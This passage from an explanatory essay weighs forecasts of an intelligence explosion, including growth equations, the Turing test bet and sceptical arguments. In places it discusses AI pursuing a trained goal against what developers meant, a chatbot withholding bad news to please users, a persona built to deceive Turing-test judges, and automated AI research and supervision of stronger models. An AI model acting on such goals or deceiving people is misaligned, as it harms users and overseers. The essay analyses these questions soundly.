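Since p is 1 plus the difference between λ and β, it exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. That is also exactly when r = λ/β exceeds 1, provided β is positive. The two numbers cross 1 together but are otherwise different, as some invented values show:

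| λ | β | r = λ/β | p = 1 + λ − β | Growth rate after A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.4 | 32% higher |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 7% higher |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 29% lower |

An r of 2 means that progress accelerates, but how sharply depends on p. With a p of 1.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and with a p of 1.1 it takes 93 per cent as long. It is easy to confuse r with p because they are equal whenever β is 1, and because Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p.

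Jones's original formula already contained a loop, in which people have ideas and the ideas allow more people to live. People take decades to grow up and train, but a new copy of an AI researcher can start work as soon as chips are available to run it. The same formula can therefore give steady growth with human researchers and runaway growth with AI ones.

The derivation also avoids Chalmers's proportionality thesis, because it requires AI researchers only to become more numerous, not cleverer. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence and would presumably do so whenever that was more productive. Without the thesis, however, the equation describes many researchers of human ability, which is very different from Good's idea of a single machine far more intelligent than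 any person.

### Solomonoff's four-year example

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had worked out an extreme case of the loop in 1985, as Ord recounts. Suppose researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. AI systems then take over the work, and they run on the computers they are improving. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year. The doubling after that takes half a year, the next a quarter, and the total is:

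2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Computers are 1,024 times as fast as at the start after the tenth doubling, which comes about a day and a half before the end of year four. The infinitely many remaining doublings all fit into that last day and a half.

In the growth equation, this corresponds to a p of 2. If λ can be at most 1, then λ must be 1 and β must be 0, which means that researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas never get harder to find. Chip research has not met these conditions. Ord points out that keeping Moore's law going has taken ever more labour and capital, and that each generation of chips takes a minimum time to produce.

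Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because a machine that thinks the same thoughts faster has not become more intelligent. The two could happen together. If each machine needed two years of its own thinking time to build a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would exceed any finite level within four years. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky used the speed argument in a 1996 article to predict a singularity by 2021, but he no longer endorses that estimate.

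### The argument in 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the argument. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of its rival Anthropic. Their involvement is a reason to take the argument seriously, but it isn't evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

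The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Such an explosion requires neither infinite growth nor Good's ultraintelligent machine. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

The first increase in the research workforce could be huge. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, a token being a fragment of text such as a short word. In one set of research tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives a workforce of 20 million. Allowing for a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared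 with the thousands of researchers at leading AI companies today. The estimate assumes that systems of expert ability would need no more compute than current ones. It also includes compute that now serves OpenAI's customers.

To show that so many researchers would make a difference, Chan and colleagues imagine the reverse. If AI companies had a tenth of their present researchers, progress would probably slow dramatically. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that ten times as many would speed it up as dramatically. A restaurant that loses nine of its ten cooks will serve far fewer meals, but if it hires ninety more, its ovens will limit how many extra meals it can serve.

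The paper concentrates on software because, as Forethought also argues, the software feedback loop has the shortest delays. Researchers can use a better model or algorithm almost immediately on chips they already own, whereas a better chip design usually takes years to bring benefits. Better chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues think the software loop may differ because machines would do a growing share of the work, so each advance would speed up more of the work on the next one.

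They name four frictions that could slow the loop or stop it:

- Diminishing returns, which are what λ and β measure. The paper cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide uncertainty.
- Limited compute and data. Researchers need chips to test their ideas and data to train on. The equation L = C × A counts the chips that run the AI researchers and leaves out the chips for their experiments.
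- Tasks that are hard to automate. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and none of it can overlap with the rest, even infinitely fast machines make the whole project only ten times faster.
- Processes that take time however many researchers there are. Training a leading model can take three months or more.

Developers might find ways around each of these frictions. For example, they can keep improving an existing model after its main training instead of waiting for a new one. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and conclude only that the loop could overcome the frictions. They also list reasons why the equation might understate the effect. One is that mediocre researchers may be unable to replace a single genius, however many of them there are, in which case a more capable AI would contribute much more than extra copies of a less capable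 one.

### Generation time and Ord's theorem

Of the four frictions, the growth equation deals worst with the time that training runs and similar processes take. The equation treats progress as continuous, as though every tiny gain in efficiency went straight back into research. In practice, gains come in rounds, because a new model cannot help with anything until it has been built. Ord shows that a true mathematical singularity depends on the generation time, which is how long one round takes.

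If dA/dt = A², with time in years and A starting at 1, A reaches infinity after one year. If the gains instead arrive once a year, A increases each year by the square of its value at the start of that year. It goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite at any given date because only a finite number of rounds fit before then.

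Ord's theorem covers growth in rounds of any length. A reaches infinity by a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite.
2. The gains in A add up to infinity.

If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds happen before any date, and each adds a finite amount to A. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many rounds fit before a finite date, and together they raise A past every level.

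Solomonoff's example meets both conditions, since his generation times add up to four years and the speed doubles with each generation. But generation times can shrink towards zero without adding up to a finite total. Suppose the first round takes two years and the nth round takes 2/n years. The first hundred rounds take more than ten years, the first thousand take about fifteen, and the total grows without limit. If the nth round instead takes 2/n² years, infinitely many rounds fit into about 3.3 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec had noticed this difference when he improved on Solomonoff's model.

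A loop that easily meets one condition still produces no singularity if it fails the other. Ord imagines a loop that multiplies A by 2^A in every round. If its generation times shrink only as 1/n, it never reaches a singularity. A much weaker loop, which adds only 1/n to A in the nth round, does reach one if its generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between AI generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI systems can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the finest chips could take decades. The fastest cycles of improvement change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower cycles continue too.

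Growth can still be faster than exponential with a minimum generation time, as in the yearly example, where every round took exactly one year. But the percentage gain per round has to keep rising. If it stays the same, growth becomes exponential once the rounds stop getting shorter.

Ord finds this last course quite plausible. Suppose each round makes AI systems 50 per cent more efficient, and automation gradually shortens the rounds from a year to a month. Growth speeds up from 1.5-fold a year to about 130-fold a year, then continues exponentially at that rate until the systems approach some limit and the curve flattens. A hyperbola might fit the data well during the speed-up, even though growth would never become infinite.

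This makes early measurements hard to interpret. A measure of AI capability that rose by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third and so on would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Many people would suspect a hyperbola from the first three months. Ord accepts that a p above 1, measured over a few years, is some evidence for an explosion. It isn't conclusive, because whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course.

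Ord's theorem applies to the singularity in the mathematical sense, but the forecast that progress will become too fast for people to follow does not depend on such a singularity. He gives the example of automation that makes AI research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve. People would then have to absorb a decade's worth of AI progress every year.

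## The forecast that machines will understand and anticipate human needs

Kurzweil's forecast of how well machines will understand people is separate from the growth equations, which do not cover the subject. It is mostly about products such as companions, assistants and search engines, which he expected people to use long before 2045.

### What the advocates predicted

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities, as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. In *The Singularity is Near*, he included understanding and responding to emotion among the kinds of intelligence that machines would master.

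Kurzweil's statements about anticipation mostly date from after December 2012, when Google hired him to work on language. In *Q&A* (2013), an interview from his first weeks there, he said he wanted computers to understand the meaning of web pages and learn the user's concerns. *Google’s new Director of Engineering, Ray Kurzweil, is building your cybernetic friend* (2013) reported that he told a small audience the same month that within some years most search queries would be "answered without you actually asking". The article also describes a search engine that knows users better than they know themselves, but this is the reporter's paraphrase. Carole Cadwalladr's interview with him in the *Observer* in February 2014 made a similar claim famous, again as a paraphrase.

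In a modest example from Kurzweil, a device detects that its user is worried about not getting enough of a certain vitamin, although the user never asks it anything. Weeks later, it alerts the user that new information about the vitamin has come out, according to TechRadar's *Google, Ray Kurzweil developing 'ambitious' intelligent A.I. search tech*. *Google’s Ray Kurzweil Envisions New Era of Search* (Rosenbush, 2014) reports the same idea of a search engine that monitors news for items a user might find helpful. In the longer term, Kurzweil wanted search to involve "being funny, getting the joke, being sexy, being loving" (quoted in BGR).

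The person in the vitamin example is already worried, so the device anticipates a preference for information. To anticipate a need, it would have to detect a deficiency in someone who had never thought about vitamins.

Kurzweil expects that by 2045 people will extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. A machine connected in this way would no longer have to infer what someone wants from their words and clicks. It could still miss a need, because a perfect record of a man's thirst would not reveal that diabetes was causing it.

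In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman treats understanding people as an unsolved problem. He wants developers to find a reliable way to make AI systems pursue "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure is the social media feed. He says its algorithms clearly understand users' short-term preferences and exploit them to keep people scrolling, against their long-term preferences.

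### Which forecasts have come true

The forecast about companions has proved fairly accurate. Chatbots designed for companionship, such as Replika and Microsoft's XiaoIce, already had many users by 2019, and people now commonly use chatbots for tutoring, advice and company. This was one of Kurzweil's better predictions for 2019, as the volunteers who assessed them rated only about a quarter true. Machines have made much less progress in caretaking, which often requires manual work.

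Search engines and chatbots can also answer paragraph-long questions, as Kurzweil told Rosenbush they would. They have improved less at anticipating what people need. Google was already showing people unrequested travel times and flight details in 2012, before he made his forecast. In 2025 OpenAI introduced Pulse, a feature that works overnight to research subjects from a user's earlier conversations and presents the results in the morning. Pulse is close to the vitamin example. But people still type billions of searches a day, so machines probably don't yet answer most queries before anyone asks.

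### The argument from superintelligence

The best argument for the forecast starts from the definition of superintelligence as a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Working out what a person wants or needs is intellectual work, so a superintelligence would probably be far better at it than the person's doctor, partner or closest friend.

The second step is plausible because people differ in this skill and improve at it with knowledge and practice. The shopkeeper who sells cola to the thirsty man may not know that weeks of thirst can be a symptom of diabetes, and a doctor who knows this does not see what the man buys. A machine with the doctor's knowledge and the shopkeeper's records could, without any mysterious insight, suggest a blood test before the man thought to ask for one.

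"Nearly all" leaves room for exceptions, though, and understanding people could be one. People often work out what others feel by imagining themselves in the same position, which may be harder for a machine without a body or feelings. But a machine could compare someone with millions of others, which no friend can do.

Intelligence also cannot make up for missing information. The same behaviour can come from different combinations of wants and mistakes, so even a perfect reasoner might have to ask people what they want.

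A harder problem is that needs depend partly on values. A climber who keeps risking his life may be harming himself, or he may be living as he should. A doctor can tell him the odds of a fatal fall, but it isn't clear that any amount of intelligence would settle which description is right.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed a way to handle such cases in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knew this would give him box B, because Fred would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

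Yudkowsky extended the idea from supplying one missing fact to improving the whole mind. He wanted a superintelligent machine to work out what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would then act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted or it could not predict them well. He also wanted it to require less agreement to block an action than to approve one.

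Under this procedure, the thirsty man's wish for cola becomes a wish for a blood test, which is what he needs. The climber's case is harder, because after much more thought one version of him might give up climbing, while another, who had considered the same facts in a different order, might not. The improved wishes of billions of people might have very little in common. Yudkowsky offered the procedure as a goal for designers and did not predict that machines would follow it. He later wrote that it was too complicated a goal for the first advanced AI.

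In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the proposal as his main example of what he calls indirect normativity, in which designers specify a method for finding the right goal and leave the machine to carry it out. His reason is that earlier generations were confident in moral beliefs that now look terrible, and ours probably contain mistakes too. Designers who wrote today's beliefs directly into a superintelligence could make those mistakes permanent.

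Bostrom also asks whose wishes the machine should include. Embryos, people with severe dementia and animals are difficult cases. The machine can't answer this by extrapolating wishes, because the choice of whose wishes to extrapolate has to come first.

Like Yudkowsky's goal, Altman's requires a machine to correct people's immediate wishes and combine the wishes of many people. Altman doesn't propose a procedure for either, but suggests that the world start a conversation about how to define "collective alignment".

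### Knowing what people mean and acting on it

A machine that understood people well enough might do what they meant without any elaborate procedure. The cognitive scientist and AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued along these lines in *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence* (2012). He criticized a scenario in which people tell a superintelligence to make them happy and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. The machine would have to understand people well enough to overpower them, yet fail to see that nobody meant this by happiness. Loosemore thought that a machine this bad at interpreting a simple request would never become clever enough to be dangerous.

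Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013) that the machine may know exactly what its developers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. Telling it about the difference helps only if it already has the goal of doing what they meant. Bensinger thought developers would have to give it that goal before it became too powerful to control.

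Loosemore answered in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) that a superintelligence would notice that the drip conflicts with nearly everything people have ever said about happiness, and would know that programmers make mistakes. If it still treated its own conclusion as infallible, it would be a poor reasoner and would make similar errors in everything else it did.

This answer works if the machine's goal is an instruction in words that it has to interpret, but not if developers have trained it to value high dopamine levels for their own sake. That machine can correctly conclude that the developers wanted something else and still start the drip, without any error of reasoning. People similarly use contraception while knowing that sexual desire evolved because it led to children. Altman's example of social media feeds is a more ordinary case of a system that learns what people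 want and uses that knowledge against their long-term preferences.

Language models have weakened Bensinger's point about timing. They learn from text what people usually mean, and developers can then use that understanding to train them to be helpful. In this respect, the models are closer to Loosemore's picture of a machine that interprets instructions with common sense. But training can still reward the wrong thing. A chatbot that learns to please its users may correctly identify that someone needs to hear bad news and still withhold it.

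### Searle's objection

Loosemore and Bensinger both assume that a machine can understand people. The American philosopher John Searle denied that a computer could understand anything just by running a program. In his Chinese room thought experiment (1980), a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce sensible answers. He understands neither the questions nor the answers, and Searle argued that the same is true of a computer running a program.

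Searle applied his Chinese room argument to Kurzweil in a 1999 review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in the *New York Review of Books*. He imagined a man who has never heard of chess and follows rules that turn symbols for positions into symbols for moves. The man could win without knowing that he was playing a game. Searle thought the same was true of Deep Blue, and that more computing power would not change this.

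Kurzweil replied that the man is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor. He argued that he himself understands English although none of his neurons do, because the understanding lies in the pattern of activity across his whole brain. Searle had already answered this kind of reply by arguing that the man could memorise all the rules and leave the room, becoming the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. But nobody could memorise rules complex enough to hold a conversation, so our intuitions about someone who had done so may be worth little.

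The dispute has little bearing on whether machines can anticipate needs, because Searle allows that the answers from the room are good. If a man describes weeks of thirst and receives advice to get a blood test, he benefits whether or not anything in the room understands him. Searle's objection matters more to Kurzweil's forecast of artificial companions and lovers, because someone who wants to be understood or loved wants more than the right replies.

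### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet and the Turing test

Mitch Kapor's doubt is easier to test than Searle's, because he expected machines to fail at conversation itself. He argued that people draw on their bodies, emotions and self-awareness when they talk, and that a machine could not learn enough about these from text. Under *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

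*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules. In each trial, three judges chat by text with one computer and three people, whom the judges must not know. Every judge spends two hours with each of the four candidates, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer has to pass two tests:

1. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
2. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

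Even a perfect imitation of a person could fail a trial. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart, ranked them at random and each named their lowest-ranked candidate as the machine, the computer would pass about 56 per cent of the time. The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer has to pass.

Developers have claimed to pass the Turing test under easier rules before. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human. Kurzweil published a conversation with the chatbot and found it lacking, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and he expected a long period of dubious claims.

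*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provides much better evidence. The researchers recruited 126 students and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. In some conversations, the researchers told GPT-4.5 or Llama to play a shy 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used slang and wrote very short messages.

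| System | Chosen as human by students | Chosen as human by Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If judges could not tell a system from a person, it would score about 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly higher than that in both groups, so judges found it more convincing than the real people. ELIZA's low score shows that they were not simply guessing, though they still chose this 1960s program over a person in almost a quarter of its games, sometimes because it seemed too rude to be an AI.

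Because of the persona, GPT-4.5 may have won by a trick of style. Jones and Bergen reply that a machine can't win through such tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person it is up against. This is only partly convincing, because if judges expect an AI to write long, polished messages, a machine that writes short, careless ones could beat a person who happens to write carefully. Style was also the most common kind of reason judges gave for their decisions.

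The experiment provides little evidence about whether GPT-4.5 could anticipate people's needs. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were trying to identify the human, and the machine's task was to mislead them. A system could do this well without being able to identify what was good for the judges, and an automated medical assistant that identified exactly what a patient needed might still be immediately recognisable as a machine.

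It also falls well short of the bet's rules, which give a judge two hours with each candidate. The median game had eight messages and lasted just over four minutes, and the judge had to divide that time between two conversations. The judges who said something strange, or tried a well-known trick for making a chatbot ignore its instructions, were the most accurate, but few judges did either. Judges who prepared for the bet would probably use both methods, and a persona that gives five-word answers might not convince them through two hours of questions. Jones and Bergen suggest longer tests and expert judges as next steps.

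Many forecasters nevertheless expect Kurzweil to win the bet. In September 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 85 per cent chance that an AI would pass the bet's version of the Turing test before 2030 (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). On a separate question about a long test in which well-informed judges try to expose the machine, they forecast the first pass for April 2029.

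## Arguments that growth in intelligence will slow or stop

People who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen tend not to distinguish between three conclusions. The first is that AI systems will help build their successors, but progress will continue at much the same pace. The second is that progress will speed up for a while and then slow again. The third is that there is a level of intelligence machines cannot pass. Such a limit would not rule out acceleration before machines reach it, just as knowing that all children eventually stop growing does not tell the parents of a ten-year-old whether a growth spurt is coming.

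David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, gives the fullest statement of the sceptical case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the claim that self-improving machines will keep improving at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for this. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even a quantity that doubles every two years takes 20.

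### The burden of proof

Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means improbable before considering the evidence, and he thinks long periods of such fast growth qualify because growth so often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over 8 billion.

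Stronger claims about an intelligence explosion need more evidence. Bostrom's curve, which reaches infinity in 18 months, needs a great deal. Chan and colleagues' claim that years of progress might fit into months is much weaker, so it needs less. Thorstad sets aside some weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration. It is also hard to judge in advance how improbable an intelligence explosion is, because no earlier technology could do the research needed to improve itself.

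### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the remaining fish get harder to catch as the easy ones are taken. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

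The broadest evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity, so dividing growth by the number of researchers gives productivity. As the blog Nintil explains, this method does not assume that progress has stalled, so it can detect falling productivity even where a technology is improving as fast as ever.

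Computer chips are the best example of falling research productivity. Chip density kept doubling on schedule, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the fall in productivity as about 6.8 per cent a year, or a halving roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found sharp declines everywhere they looked, in single products, firms and whole industries. They conclude that growth stayed exponential because large increases in research effort made up for the decline.

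Thorstad doubts that AI systems doing research would escape the problem of new ideas getting harder to find. He accepts that part of the problem is human, because people have to learn more and more before they can contribute, and machines would be much better at this. But he thinks the main cause is that the easier ideas get found first, which leaves harder ones for any researcher, human or machine.

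Progress can accelerate even if productivity per researcher falls, because total progress also depends on the number of researchers. For example, chip density doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, while research effort doubled a little over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, so r, the returns to research effort, is about 5.

Each doubling of chip density made researchers only about 13 per cent less productive. If chips had done the research themselves, doubling their density would also have doubled the number of researchers. Twice as many researchers, each 13 per cent less productive, would have made progress about 75 per cent faster, provided they did not duplicate one another's work. Chip progress did not accelerate in this way because the researchers were people, whose number grew by only about 7 per cent a year.

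This calculation doesn't transfer directly to AI. Chips that designed better chips would still have had to wait for factories, and the estimates of r that Chan and colleagues cite for AI software are much lower, though still above 1. But the calculation does mean that the sceptics' best data are compatible with acceleration. Thorstad points out that even a mild decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement, but the workforce compounds too, and the outcome depends on which changes faster. He also allows that the decline may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

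### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process can also slow down because one part of it cannot go any faster. Thorstad and Chan and colleagues both raise this problem, and Thorstad gives reasons to expect it in some parts of AI research. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for decades, so existing versions may be close to the best possible. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can suddenly build those thousands of times faster.

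Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, makes a similar objection to current systems in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. He argues that an AI cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. This is a good objection to a program working alone, but AI companies already provide the chips, training runs and testing, so a company can complete the loop of self-improvement even if no single program could. The slow steps would limit the loop's speed, but progress could still become much faster than it is now.

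Thorstad again uses chips as his example of physical limits. Packing in more transistors takes more energy, which overheats the circuit. New plants cost billions of dollars. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and below that size quantum effects start to interfere. He reports that most forecasters think Moore's law has ended or will end this decade.

Intelligence, like any real process, has a physical limit. The human brain proves that physics allows human-level intelligence in about 1.4 kilograms of matter running on roughly 20 watts. The brain had to fit through a birth canal, run on the food people could gather, and be built from cells whose signals travel millions of times more slowly than light. A data centre has none of these constraints, so it would be a strange coincidence if the limit for machines were just above the level that evolution reached.

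### Whether intelligence keeps up with computing power

Thorstad's last reason for doubt is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have been about 33 million times more intelligent in 2022 than in 1972, which few people would accept.

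The chess and Go results depend heavily on the choice of scale. Players' strength in both games is usually given as an Elo rating, which is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent in their games, and a player rated 800 points above can expect to score about a hundred times as much. A program that gains 100 Elo points every year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. The choice of scale explains less about weather forecasts, because temperature errors are measured in degrees, which are a linear scale.

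Thorstad can reply that advocates should then produce a scale on which intelligence grows explosively, and explain why a high score on it would bring great power. This is a fair demand to make of Good and Chalmers, but it has less force against the growth equation, which requires only more AI researchers, not cleverer ones.

### Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Turing's computer. Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single point in the history of computing, and the most favourable one, because nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Sceptics can agree that gains were large then and still expect them to shrink. Thorstad adds that the example concerns the wrong ability, because Turing's machines were not obviously able to design anything.

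Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, or little resistance to improvement. Thorstad finds some of them plausible but too weak. For example, a new AI might improve by reading the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library and has made only limited progress with it. He thinks other reasons, such as the possibility that one clever software insight leads straight to superintelligence, restate the hope without adding evidence.

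Thorstad also accuses Bostrom of misreading history. Bostrom derives hyperbolic growth by assuming that computers double in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, so that recalcitrance (resistance to improvement) falls as capacity rises. Thorstad replies that the effort behind each doubling grew 18-fold, and that intelligence did not double along with hardware.

The 18-fold increase weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. Recalcitrance in his formula is the effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling. Doubling density in 2014 took 18 times the effort it took in 1971, but added about three million times as many transistors. Recalcitrance measured in transistors therefore fell enormously, almost as Bostrom supposed. Thorstad's reply then depends on his other claim, that improvements in intelligence lag far behind improvements in hardware.

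Thorstad continued to defend his position after the paper came out, in an interview for *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety. He argued for concentrating on present problems such as poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (MIT Technology Review, 2011) that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake and expected it to be especially strong for the brain. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their explanation that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors.

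AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of brain science. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, so they were arguing for a later date rather than a limit on intelligence.

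Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. Today's language models support his general point but not his method, since they came from neither an understanding of the brain nor a copy of it. The complexity brake may still apply to AI research itself if each improvement in training requires more specialised knowledge than the last, which would be another case of ideas getting harder to find.

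### Walsh's six arguments

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) predicted superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but did not expect runaway growth in their intelligence.

His best-known argument, adapted from Vinge, is that faster hardware alone does not produce intelligence, since a dog is unlikely to play chess however fast it thinks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) replies that machines might also have better mental representations, which would improve the quality of their thinking. A simpler reply is that the forecast is about machines that can already do AI research. Speed is useless to a mind that cannot do the task at all, but a researcher who thinks ten times faster gets more done.

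Walsh also objects to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. He argues that Copernicus and Darwin taught us that we are not special, and that nobody has said whether machines must pass the average person or the cleverest one. In the growth equation, human ability matters because people currently do most AI research, so the pace changes when machines can replace them at it. This threshold would exist even if human intelligence were nothing special.

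Walsh regards what he calls the meta-intelligence argument as one of the strongest. He distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to get better at learning tasks. In 2016, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but recognising speech did nothing to improve deep learning, which only humans improved. People also find it much easier to learn French than to become better at learning in general.

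This was a good description of AI systems in 2016, but the systems of 2026 write programs and run experiments, the skills needed to improve a learning algorithm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's model research and development. "Leads" here means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

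Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week. The agents came close to solving it in 800 hours of combined work, though people had chosen the problem. These accounts come from the company itself, and leading a quarter of the work is far from replacing the researchers. Walsh's distinction between doing and improving still holds, but machines can now do some of both.

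His remaining arguments concern diminishing returns and limits. Like Chalmers, he describes a chain of machines whose gains keep halving, so intelligence never passes a fixed level. Gwern quotes a more specific version from the technologist Ramez Naam. Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team (the square root of 2), or 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

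However, Naam's example undermines his rule. Under that rule, the human team could have designed only a mind equal to itself, yet the example starts with the team building one twice as good. The team could have done so by taking longer or by building on earlier work, and the AI could do both too.

Walsh's argument from computational complexity is mathematically solid. If the work doubles with every item added to a problem, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more items in the same time. Some problems have no general solution on any computer. But people face the same limits and still do science by using approximations. Walsh concedes that much of this theory concerns worst cases and that AI relies on approximations too, although he thinks these also have limits. Nobody has shown that improving an AI system is intractable.

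He also sees no reason to think that people are close to a general limit to intelligence, and little reason to be sure that such a limit is far above us. Yampolskiy (2017) made many of the same arguments as Walsh a year earlier, in *The Singularity May Be Near*, but leaned towards expecting an intelligence explosion after weighing them against the case for one.

### Chollet on body, environment and culture

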